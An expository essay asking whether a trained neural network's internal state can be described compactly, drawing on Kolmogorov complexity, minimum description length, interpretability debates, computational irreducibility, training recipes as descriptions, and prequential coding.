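# Whether the Internal State of a Trained Neural Network Admits a Compact Description

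## What is a network's internal state, and what would describe it compactly?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. A programmer chooses the operations, but the numbers they use come from training, an automatic process that adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, contain billions of these numbers. Whether a much shorter description could replace them is an open question. The question is confusing because people who ask it want different things: a smaller file, an explanation of how the network reaches its answers, or a few sentences on what it has learned.

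In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every number in a network at every moment of its training, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity rather than lack of access. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that they could inspect everything inside a trained image recogniser, but neither they nor anyone they knew could say how it told a cat from a dog.

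### Weights and activations

A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of weights, the numbers learned in training. The network consists of small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes on to the next layer. A positive weight lets one unit excite another, and a negative weight lets it inhibit the other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next.

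The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text and compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually followed. It then works out, for every weight, which small change would have improved the prediction, and changes all the weights at once:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, ∇L is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of models whose weights, data and intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI has made public. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Later phases, including the one that turns a text predictor into an assistant, adjusted the same weights further. Once training stops, the weights do not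 change from one input to the next.

Activations exist only while the network processes a particular input, and a different input produces different ones. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, according to the table of architectures in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Counting only the vector that leaves each layer, that makes 131,072 numbers per token, or roughly one for every 53,000 weights. Each token has its own set of activations, and Olmo 3 accepts about 65,000 tokens at a time, so an input of that length produces about 8.5 billion numbers, more than there are weights.

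"Internal state" covers both the weights, which hold what training has stored, and the activations, which hold what the network is currently computing. A short description of one does not necessarily provide a short description of the other.

### Distributed storage

The weights are hard to describe partly because of how they hold information. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted a local scheme, in which each item has its own unit, with a distributed one. In a distributed scheme, each item is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items.

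Their example is the fact that chimpanzees like onions. Training stores this fact by making very slight changes to a very large number of weights. When the chimpanzee pattern is active, the changes all push in the same direction and together have a large effect, but for unrelated patterns they mostly cancel. Because the gorilla pattern overlaps with the chimpanzee pattern, the network also becomes more likely to represent gorillas as liking onions. The fact is stored across many weights, each of which also helps to store many other facts.

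Networks differ in how narrowly they store knowledge of a subject. In *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 open models on 525 subjects from Wikipedia. They studied the MLP layers, which hold much of a language model's factual knowledge. For each subject, they found the groups of weights that responded most strongly to questions about it, switched off between 10 and 50 per cent of the groups, and measured how much accuracy fell on that subject and on unrelated ones. In models that knew more, the loss of accuracy was more confined to the subject. The correlation between knowledge and this kind of specialisation was 0.92. Stronger models apparently store each subject in fewer weights, though there is still no one-to-one match between weights and facts.

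Distributed storage rules out describing the weights with an index that lists each fact beside the weights that hold it, but the weights could still have a short description of another kind. For example, a short program can print any number of digits of π, even though no single digit stands for anything.

### Counting bits

The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to state the object in an agreed language. The plainest description of a network is a list of its weights. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take 1.12 × 10^11 bits, or 14 gigabytes. A page of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each holds 24,000 bits, so a one-page description would be more than four million times shorter than the list, and a 300-page book would be about 15,000 times shorter.

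A list ignores any regularity in what it lists. Grünwald illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly just contains the sequence. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones but no other pattern, and it can be compressed to a fixed fraction of its length.

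Many different programs will output a given object x and then halt. The size in bits of the smallest of them is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). The definition seems to depend on the programming language, and it does, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a number c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x,

because a program in A can always begin with an interpreter for B. If the interpreter takes ten million bits, that is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the 14 gigabytes, and the choice of language hardly matters.

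The choice of description language matters at the scale of a page. A difference of ten million bits between languages would far exceed a 24,000-bit description, and a designer could even build an entire network into a language as a single command. Grünwald raises the same difficulty for small samples of data, where the result can depend on arbitrary details of syntax. A claim that a network "fits on a page" therefore has no definite meaning until someone states what the reader of the page already has. In addition, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Researchers can lower the upper limit by finding shorter descriptions, but they have no general method for knowing when they have reached the shortest.

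In practice they use narrower languages and often split the message in two. Grünwald's example is a set of points on a graph. A sender can state a curve and then the distance of each point from it. A curve with many bends takes more bits to state and leaves smaller distances to send, while a straight line is cheap and leaves large ones. The minimum description length principle (MDL) selects the hypothesis H that minimises

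L(H) + L(D|H),

the bits for the model plus the bits for the data D given the model.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, apply this to networks. Alice and Bob both have a list of inputs X, and Alice wants to send Bob the correct outputs Y. She first sends the weights h of a network, then the outputs in a code based on the network's predictions. The total is

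−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y|X; h).

The second term is the ordinary training loss in bits. An output that the network gave probability 1/2 adds one bit, and an output that it gave probability 1/1,024 adds ten. The first term depends on α, the probability that Alice and Bob have agreed to give each possible setting of the weights. If they treat all 16-bit settings alike, every 7-billion-weight network takes the full 1.12 × 10^11 bits, or 14 gigabytes, however orderly its weights are. This figure is an upper limit, because a better choice of α gives orderly settings shorter codes. Shaw and colleagues cite several methods that do this, and note that counting parameters can badly overstate a network's complexity.

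Under MDL, the shorter of two networks that predict equally well is better, but the penalty for size is small when there is a lot of data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining text at 5.93 trillion tokens, or 23.7 terabytes at four bytes a token, about 1,700 times the size of the weights. Sending all the weights uncompressed therefore adds only about a fiftieth of a bit per token to Alice's message. This shortens the total message if the weights improve her predictions by more than that on average, so a good description of the data can include a very long description of the network.

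### A copy, an explanation or a summary

An exact description reproduces the object bit for bit, while a lossy one reproduces it approximately and means little unless we specify how close the result is and in what respect. Closeness in weights is different from closeness in behaviour, since two lists of weights can differ in every entry and behave almost identically. We also need to specify what counts as behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording observe that tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games and that three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Those rules would match the results of a network that plays perfectly, but not necessarily its moves, since a position may offer several that are equally safe.

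Arguments about compact descriptions tend to run together three standards that a description might meet.

A **compressed copy** is a smaller file that reproduces the network's behaviour, exactly or within a stated tolerance. It doesn't have to be understandable to people. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers had shrunk networks for a standard image-recognition benchmark to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the result was not meaningfully understandable to humans.

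A **mechanistic explanation** describes, step by step, how a network computes its outputs, and is checked against the network's internals. The field has no agreed formal definition, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. Most researchers work on the assumption that activations encode intermediate variables ("features"), that groups of connected parts ("circuits") combine them, and that the result is an algorithm a person could follow.

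A **summary** keeps some facts about the state and drops the rest. The temperature and pressure of a gas summarize the motion of all its atoms. They can be used to predict the force on a piston, but not what any particular atom will do. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be summarized this way for complex tasks, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and each brain cell may be unique. Trained weights seem more like brain cells than gas atoms in this respect.

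A hypothetical network shows how a summary, a compressed copy and an explanation can differ. Suppose a network sorts lists of ten digits using one hidden unit for each of the 10^10 possible lists. Each unit switches on only for its own list, and its outgoing weights encode the sorted version. The network is a lookup table, and its stored answers take up 50 gigabytes at four bits a digit. "It sorts" is a good summary of this network. A ten-line sorting program is an excellent compressed copy, because it gives the same output for every list. But the program is a false explanation of how the network works, because it compares and swaps digits and the network does neither.

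If the stored answers are random digits instead, the network still finds the unit for the given list and reads off its weights, so one sentence still explains the mechanism. But the ten-line program no longer reproduces the network, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the table does, because random digits do not compress. It seems fair to object that an account that leaves out 50 gigabytes of contents has not explained the outputs. This objection also applies to language models, which store a great many facts that follow from no rule.

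### The function and the network that computes it

The sorting program described the function, meaning which output goes with each input, but got the implementation wrong. Kolmogorov complexity applies to both. Shaw and colleagues write K(f) for the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. K(f) can never be much more than K(θ), the complexity of the weights, because the weights and a short program to run them are enough to compute f. But it can be far less. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights don't affect the output, yet an exact description of θ has to include them. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged, but specifying the order of 4,096 distinct units takes about 43,000 bits.

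*Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses deep linear networks, which are about the simplest networks with several layers. It finds solutions that compute the same function but have different internal representations and differ in how well they withstand noise.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same function can have a neat or a messy implementation. Its networks take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so running one over every pixel draws a picture, and every hidden unit has a picture of its own. One network, which came from an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder, draws a skull. A second, trained in the conventional way, draws the same skull. Internally, the evolved network resembles tidy software in which each function appears once, while the trained one resembles spaghetti code,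 with the same job done in several places and unrelated jobs entangled. Varying single weights gave far better control over the image's underlying concepts in the evolved network than in the trained one. These are toy networks, and the paper offers its extension to large models as a hypothesis.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, trained to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A two-state finite-state machine computes this function, and all 30 networks get it right every time. To find out which units carried the answer, the team replaced the activations of a chosen set of units with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match that input. The smallest set for which it did so more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten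 networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Language models showed the same spread on a sentence-completion task. The small version of GPT-2 needed three attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, while five models of the same design, trained the same way from different random seeds, needed two each. Outputs do not always reveal such differences. He and colleagues construct two networks with identical input–output behaviour at a given delay, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording from one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

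## Why might no short description exist?

A two-state machine describes what He and colleagues' odd-or-even networks compute. Nobody has an equally short description of a language model, and several writers doubt that one exists. Some point to the world the network has learned about, others to the number of weights, and others to the kind of computation that training tends to produce. These reasons support different conclusions, because a network could have a short explanation but no short compressed copy, or the reverse.

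### A complicated world

Lillicrap and Kording start from tic-tac-toe and Go. A tic-tac-toe player can rank the three rules for unbeatable play by importance. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position, and writers of instructional books have long tried to distil the game, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording call the rules of Go heavy-tailed, meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them can still improve a lot by learning the rest.

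A made-up example shows how much the less valuable rules can matter together. Suppose a game has a million useful rules. If each is worth half as much as the one before, the first ten contain 99.9 per cent of the total value, and a player can ignore the rest. If instead the second rule is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much as the first, and so on, the first ten contain about 20 per cent of the value and the first thousand about 52 per cent.

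They argue from this that a network that plays Go well has to reflect the complexity of Go. A system that does many things as well as people do has to reflect the complexity of all of them, so it should compress less well than a network that only plays Go or recognises images. Simplified versions tend to perform badly in complex domains, so broadly capable systems should be hard, or even impossible, to compress to a small size.

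The argument depends on the premise that the world itself does not compress, which Lillicrap and Kording illustrate with balloons. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. Nobody could derive these facts from a few principles. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and Lillicrap and Kording guess that they know "possibly megabytes" about each, and certainly more than a few bytes. The total could therefore be anywhere from 300 kilobytes at ten bytes per category (a hundred pages of text) to 30 gigabytes at a megabyte per category (about twice the size of the weights of the smaller Olmo 3).

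Their only measurement is that the methods of 2019 could compress ImageNet networks to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, but no further. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 200 kilobytes, or 67 pages of characters. This limit does not prove that no shorter description exists.

The number of possible games of Go does not show that playing it well takes many rules. Lillicrap and Kording stress this number, which is about 10^1600 even if we count only 800 moves with 100 options each. But Nim has more possible games than Go when its piles are large enough, and one rule gives perfect play. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The rule is to write the pile sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave an even number of ones in every column.

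In principle, a short program could play Go perfectly. The rules fit on a page, and a few more lines of code could search every continuation to the end, although the search would never finish in practice. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar puzzle in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without any human games. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large. They answer that the amount of structure to learn depends on the learner's computing power. Playing Go well seems to require many rules of thumb because players have limited time. Knowledge about balloons is different, because no amount of computation would derive a song about them from the physics of rubber.

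For facts of this kind, the argument counts against the existence of a short compressed copy, because a copy that answers questions about balloons has to contain the answers. A short mechanistic explanation could still exist, just as we can explain briefly how an ordinary database works without listing its contents.

Suppose a company keeps ten million customer records, each containing 100 bytes of arbitrary codes that cannot be compressed. The records take up one gigabyte, and the database engine, the program that finds and returns them, takes up one megabyte. No file much smaller than a gigabyte could answer every query correctly, but a short description can explain how the engine answers one. The records are sorted by customer number. The engine checks the middle record, discards the half that cannot contain the requested number, and repeats. Because 2^24 is about 16.8 million, it needs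 at most 24 comparisons to find the right record. The same description applies to all ten million answers. Combined with the 100 bytes of a particular record, it fully explains that answer, and reading the other 9,999,999 records would not help anyone understand the mechanism better.

If a language model worked like a database, its facts could be incompressible even though its mechanism had a short description. But the comparison requires a network to keep its mechanism separate from its stored facts, and networks do not do this neatly. Adding a record about chimpanzees to a database leaves the gorilla record unchanged, whereas in the distributed scheme of Hinton and colleagues, learning about chimpanzees also changes what is stored about gorillas. This overlap between stored items is part of how networks generalise, and a mechanism that only retrieved records would not explain it. Hong and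 colleagues' finding that stronger models confine each subject to fewer weights makes the comparison with a database somewhat more plausible, but a mechanistic explanation would still have to cover how the stored items affect one another.

Lillicrap and Kording leave room for some kind of explanation. They imagine an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training it. A description of the database engine alone would fail this demanding test, because someone would still have to fill in the records.

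Writers on AI risk have argued about whether a different design would be easier to read. People on the forum LessWrong came to describe trained networks as "giant inscrutable matrices", and some of these writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, took the networks' unreadability as a reason to look for another kind of system. 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, replied that the difficulty comes from the domain and has little to do with matrices. Any model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to read, because it would have to represent everything that people write about. Matrices may even be the easiest to study of the systems known to be capable of general intelligence, because researchers can read every weight exactly, whereas measuring the strength of one connection in a brain can be a large undertaking.

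Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, considers what would happen if programmers wrote facts about the world into source code by hand. They might start with "tires are usually black", but some types of tire are not black, and black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. With similar qualifications for everything else in the world, the code would become so long and complicated that it would be inscrutable too.

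1a3orn is probably right that the domain sets a minimum difficulty, but the way a network learns can add a lot more. The two skull-drawing networks of Kumar and colleagues had the same domain, yet one was far more tangled than the other. 1a3orn does not conclude that explanation is hopeless. The essay imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables and calls the movements of the stars inscrutable, shortly before Kepler used those tables to discover his laws. Kepler succeeded because the planets all follow the same few regularities, and facts about balloons and tyres may not share any such regularities.

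Some neuroscientists expect the brain to have a middle-level description, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a lossy model could be useful, for instance in predicting eye movements. But they object to the analogy because each brain cell is unique, and because a gas atom's past soon stops mattering, whereas a brain cell may carry traces of events as far back as the animal's birth. They add that a middle-level model could not perform the brain's tasks in domains where the environment has no compact description.

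Simon and colleagues defend the analogy for trained networks, but the theory they hope for, which they call learning mechanics, would predict coarse statistics such as a network's performance on new data. They expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Researchers already have simple formulas for how a model's error falls as it grows and trains on more data. These formulas can be short because they don't depend on whether the training data was about balloons or kites. They are summaries in the same sense as temperature, and Lillicrap and Kording's objection doesn't rule them out, because it applies only to summaries that could also perform the task.

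### Size and rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that an advanced model's behaviour is unlikely to fit in the kind of explanation people want, which is one they can hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation would probably have to be less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, this would suggest that developers could make the model orders of magnitude more efficient and had never needed such a complex system, but apparently they do need one.

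A terabyte is a billion times larger than a kilobyte, so it is hard to dispute that a kilobyte is too small for a compressed copy of the model. It might not even hold what an adult knows about balloons. But the argument treats an explanation as a replacement for the model. The database engine explains every answer the company's system gives, even though the company still can't delete its records. Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention that models often keep most of their behaviour after someone removes entire layers, which they take as a reason to study patterns of activity across many units rather than single parts. The finding also suggests that some of those terabytes are unnecessary, but removing a few layers shrinks a model by far less than a factor of a billion.

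The neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton remarked in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, develops a similar idea into a proof by contradiction. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model, which Cheng defines as describing its behaviour on every input with a set of human-readable rules. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system. Engineers built these programs, which dominated AI in the 1980s, by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are less capable than language models, so the rules cannot cover everything the model does. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are exactly those that rules cannot capture.

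The proof relies too heavily on history. The expert systems that proved weak were the ones people managed to write by hand. A complete set of rules recovered from a language model would, by assumption, do everything the model does, so we can't judge its capability from the record of the 1980s. Cheng replies that the obstacle is one of principle. In the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a master butcher's best cut depends at once on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the wear on the blade, each of which affects the others. Cheng argues that discrete rules can't capture this kind of knowledge because it is continuous. However, a language model's weights are numbers with a limited number of bits, and the computer that runs it already follows discrete rules. A complete set of rules therefore exists, but it is far too long to read, so the objection is again about length.

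Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes the trade-off between length and accuracy precise. An explanation of a model f is a simpler function g that approximates it. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if

K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is short. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

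The theorem nearly restates the definition of Kolmogorov complexity and gives no value for K(f). If a one-megabyte program could reproduce a 14-gigabyte network, the theorem would allow a perfect one-megabyte explanation. It also does not determine whether a shorter explanation fails on one obscure input or on half of all inputs.

Rao tries to answer this last question for functions that assign a random bit to each input. Rao's counting argument shows that an explanation up to about 18 per cent as long as the full table of outputs must be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for any explanation noticeably shorter than the table, but a program that stores 60 per cent of the table and prints zero for everything else is wrong for only about 20 per cent of the inputs. So even for a function with no pattern, accuracy declines gradually as the explanation gets shorter,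 and a trained network has many patterns.

For smooth functions, Rao finds that the length of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The construction behind this result divides the input space into a grid and gives one output for each cell. With 100 inputs and ten divisions for each, the grid has 10^100 cells. But many functions of 100 inputs have much shorter descriptions, because they consist of steps that each involve only a few numbers. For example, adding 100 numbers takes 99 additions of two numbers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) relies on a mathematical result that deep networks of moderate size can approximate such functions efficiently, and predicts that explanations of these networks will grow much more slowly than the grid.

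A short explanation of a network could still be unreadable. The hope that people could read it rests on the conjecture that the regularities a network uses to solve a task often correspond to concepts people use to understand that task. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* calls this conjecture explanatory optimism, and it can fail for a given model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a better argument about rare cases. They argue that much of a model's complexity comes from handling situations where no simple rule gives the right answer. An account of the model's core features leaves out these situations, where the risks often arise. If a simplified account correctly predicts a model's response to 99.99 per cent of requests, and the model handles 100 million requests a day, the account is wrong 10,000 times a day. Anyone who wants to misuse the model will look for those requests.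 Rao likewise distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst error, which can be large even when the average is small.

Compression can preserve exceptions, though. English forms most past tenses by adding "-ed", and a couple of hundred irregular verbs must be listed separately. The rule and the list together are much shorter than a table of every verb, and they still produce "went". In the two-part message of MDL, the exceptions go in the second part. Each one lengthens the message, and if exceptions are as heavy-tailed as the rules of Go, the list may take up most of it. Rare cases therefore make compressed copies longer, but they are a more serious problem for summaries and simplified mechanisms, which usually leave exceptions out without listing what is missing. Researchers can look for some of these gaps by testing a simplified model on unfamiliar inputs.

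An explanation also doesn't need to fit in a paragraph to be useful. A mechanic repairing an aircraft's landing gear can read that chapter of the maintenance manual without memorising the rest. Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited region of inputs. A million-page explanation of a language model might still be useful if answering each question took only a few pages. This only works if the network's parts are reasonably separate, because if every answer depended on most of the network, each question would require reading most of the explanation.

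Hendrycks and Hiscott object to step-by-step mechanistic explanations, but not to short descriptions in general. They accept higher-level summaries and favour representation engineering, a group of methods that find patterns of activity across many units and use them to strengthen or weaken traits such as honesty.

### Processes with no shortcut

We can work out the day of the week a million days from now by dividing a million by seven and counting forward by the remainder. Other processes seem to have no such shortcut, and the only way to learn the result is to carry out every step or do an equivalent amount of work. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls these processes computationally irreducible. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he argues that training usually finds processes of this kind.

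Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than a language model. One is a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With three colours there are 27 combinations, and a rule has to give an outcome for each. Wolfram wanted a rule whose pattern, starting from a single coloured cell, would last exactly 40 steps before dying out. He started with a blank rule, changed one outcome at a time at random, and discarded changes that took the lifetime further from 40. The search succeeded, and repeating it with different random changes produced different rules. None of them appeared to use a clear procedure for reaching 40.

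In another experiment, each cell could follow either of two rules at each step, and the search looked for an arrangement of rules that made the pattern last exactly 50 steps. A person can construct a simple solution by using the second rule once, in the right place. The search usually found a more complicated solution instead. Wolfram then used a similar method to approximate a simple numerical function. This took 50,000 random changes, and again he could not identify a mechanism in the result.

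Wolfram infers that training keeps whatever gives the right output, whether or not a person could follow it. Even very simple programs often behave in complicated ways, so the process that training finds is likely to be complicated too, and probably irreducible. He compares it to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the pattern is that those stones were available. We should therefore not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. Wolfram also thinks that developers who insisted on understandable systems would lose much of the power that makes machine learning useful.

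Irreducibility concerns how much computation a process takes, which is separate from how many bits describe it. Each of the 27 outcomes in Wolfram's automaton is one of three colours, so the rule takes only about 43 bits (27 × log₂ 3), even though the system's behaviour looks erratic. A similar case in arithmetic is the procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1. One sentence describes the procedure completely, but nobody has proved that it reaches 1 from every starting number.

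The argument therefore casts doubt on any mechanistic explanation that would let us predict what a network does without running it, and on any summary that guarantees something about all inputs, but not on a compressed copy of the network. The lack of a shortcut hardly matters for a single input, because running the network is easy. But nobody can run a language model on every possible text to check that it never gives a certain kind of answer. Wolfram likewise concludes that we can guarantee in advance what a system will do only if it is reducible.

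His evidence that trained networks are irreducible is fairly weak. It consists largely of pictures in which he could not see a mechanism, and he says we can expect the processes to be irreducible but does not prove that they are. As 1a3orn points out, researchers have reverse-engineered some small networks. The 40-step task may also be a poor guide to language models. Any rule that happens to last 40 steps passes the test, whereas a language model has to fit trillions of tokens with the same weights, which should favour mechanisms that work in many cases.

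But Wolfram also says that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts do exist. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, provides a good example. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the whole grid, while a limited one would do better to learn which kinds of object appear and how they behave. One of these objects, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so we can work out without a simulation that it will move 1,000 cells diagonally in 4,000 steps if nothing gets in its way. A catalogue of such objects is longer than the rules of the game, but much more useful for predicting what will happen. Likewise, the best explanation of a network might be longer than its shortest compressed copy.

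*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) takes a similar view of training. Some of the difficulty may be irreducible, partly because the outcome is sensitive to the starting weights, but replacing many details with a few broader variables, known as coarse-graining, might still simplify the system. Wolfram is less hopeful that the variables we find this way will be the ones we want. Large networks produce smooth training curves, much as the molecules of a gas produce smooth flow. He suspects that such regularities, like an EEG recording of a brain's electrical activity, may reveal little about the information being processed.

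## Does the training program count as a short description?

Wolfram's 43-bit rule produces a pattern that looks erratic, and a trained network may be similar. A training program produces the network's weights and is usually far shorter than they are. Rerunning the program exactly would produce the same network. The program is therefore a description of the network in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, whether or not it explains anything about the network.

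### The length of the recipe

Training turns data into weights, so it is a function in the mathematical sense. For any function f that a program can compute, Finzi and colleagues cite the inequality

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

which holds because a program can first produce x and then apply f to it. For training, this gives

K(θ) ≤ ℓ(code) + ℓ(data) + ℓ(seed) + ℓ(settings) + c,

where ℓ is a length in bits. The seed is a number that starts the random-number generator, which picks the initial weights and the order of the data. The settings are choices such as the step size η and the number of layers.

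A reader who already has the data needs only the other items. A plain training program for a language model might be 300 lines of 40 characters, or 12 kilobytes, if the programming language already includes matrix multiplication. That is more than a million times shorter than the 14 gigabytes of weights in the smaller Olmo 3 model. Adding 100 megabytes of supporting software would still leave the description under 1 per cent of the size of the weights.

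If the description has to include the training data, it is much longer than a list of the weights. Olmo 3's pretraining text takes up 23.7 terabytes, and even compressed tenfold it would be about 170 times as large as the weights. Assuming that the reader already has the text also sidesteps Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons, because the recipe can leave out the song about red balloons only if the reader has the text that contains it.

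AlphaZero needed no such library, because it learned from games against itself. Finzi and colleagues estimate that its weights store megabytes of information, yet the Kolmogorov complexity of those weights can't be much more than the length of a short program that contains the rules, the learning algorithm and a seed. So a large network can have a very short description even if nobody can see a pattern in its weights.

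All this assumes that a second run gives exactly the same weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, note that two people training the same network must make the same random choices, which they can do by agreeing on a seed. Rounding can also make runs differ. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the fours to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends at 1,000. If it adds the fours together first, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. The processors that run training split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can change from run to run unless the programmer fixes it. The small differences may grow over many updates until the same recipe gives a different network. An exact description of a network from such a run also needs a record of the rounding.

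### The cost of unpacking it

Someone has to carry out the recipe before it can be used to answer any question about the network. By the estimate that Finzi and colleagues use, training N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running the finished network takes about 2N per token. With 7 billion weights and 5.9 trillion tokens, training takes about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. Getting one prediction from the recipe therefore takes about 18 trillion times as many operations as getting it from the weights. Carrying out the recipe also produces the same 14 gigabytes of weights, which are as hard to understand as before.

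The training recipe is thus a compressed copy of the network that takes an enormous amount of computation to unpack. It explains almost nothing about how the network works, because "change each weight to reduce the error" applies equally to a network that translates French and one that plays chess.

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this effort in 1988. An object's logical depth is the time that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it:

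depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : p outputs x and ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + s },

where s is the number of extra bits allowed. Grünwald's repeating sequence 0001 is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. His coin tosses are shallow too, since their shortest program contains the whole sequence and only has to print it. A deep object has a short description that takes a long time to unpack, and any faster description is much longer.

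A network's weights look deep to someone who has the training text, though proving that they are would require ruling out a fast program about as short as the training recipe. If the text isn't given, the recipe has to include it, which makes the recipe far longer than the list of weights. The recipe is then far from the shortest program, so it doesn't show whether the weights are deep.

Time-bounded description length starts from the other end. It fixes a time limit T and asks for the shortest program that meets it:

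K_T(x) = min { ℓ(p) : p outputs x within T steps }.

Olmo 3's weights can be described in kilobytes if the training text is available and the computation can run to 2.5 × 10^23 operations. If there is only time to read a file, the shortest known description may take gigabytes. Starting from weights saved halfway through training doesn't help, because they would halve the remaining computation but take up 14 gigabytes themselves.

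### Sending a network without its weights

In the two-part message of MDL, Alice sends Bob the weights and then the outputs. Prequential coding, a method that Blier and Ollivier applied to image classifiers, drops the first part. Alice and Bob both have the images, the training program and the seed, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first few labels in a code that treats all classes alike. Both of them train on these labels and get identical networks. Alice then encodes the next batch using that network's predictions, Bob decodes it, and both retrain on everything sent so far. By the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the same final network as Alice, although she never sent him a weight. The length of the message is

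L_preq = Σ_i −log₂ p_(i−1)(y_i | x_i),

where p_(i−1) is the prediction of the network trained on the first i − 1 labels. In practice, Alice and Bob retrain only at intervals.

Blier and Ollivier tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Sending the labels without a model takes 166,000 bits. The prequential message took 45,300 bits, or less than 6 kilobytes, and the final network classified 93.3 per cent of new images correctly. Listing the weights of a network of similar accuracy as 32-bit numbers would take more than 428 million bits. For 60,000 handwritten digits, the message took 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 without a model. These savings depend on real regularities in the labels. Randomly assigned labels almost never have a code noticeably shorter than the one without a model, because there are far fewer short codes than possible sets of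 labels.

The length of each label's code is the network's loss on that example before training on it, so the length of the whole message is the area under the loss curve. Some of that area would remain even if Bob had the final network from the start. Blier and Ollivier interpret the rest as the information the weights contain about the data.

Suppose a language model trains on a billion tokens. Its loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 3 over the first 100 million tokens, then stays flat. The whole message takes 3.35 billion bits. If Bob already had the final network, he would still need 3 billion bits, so the remaining 350 million, or about 44 megabytes, count as the description of the network.

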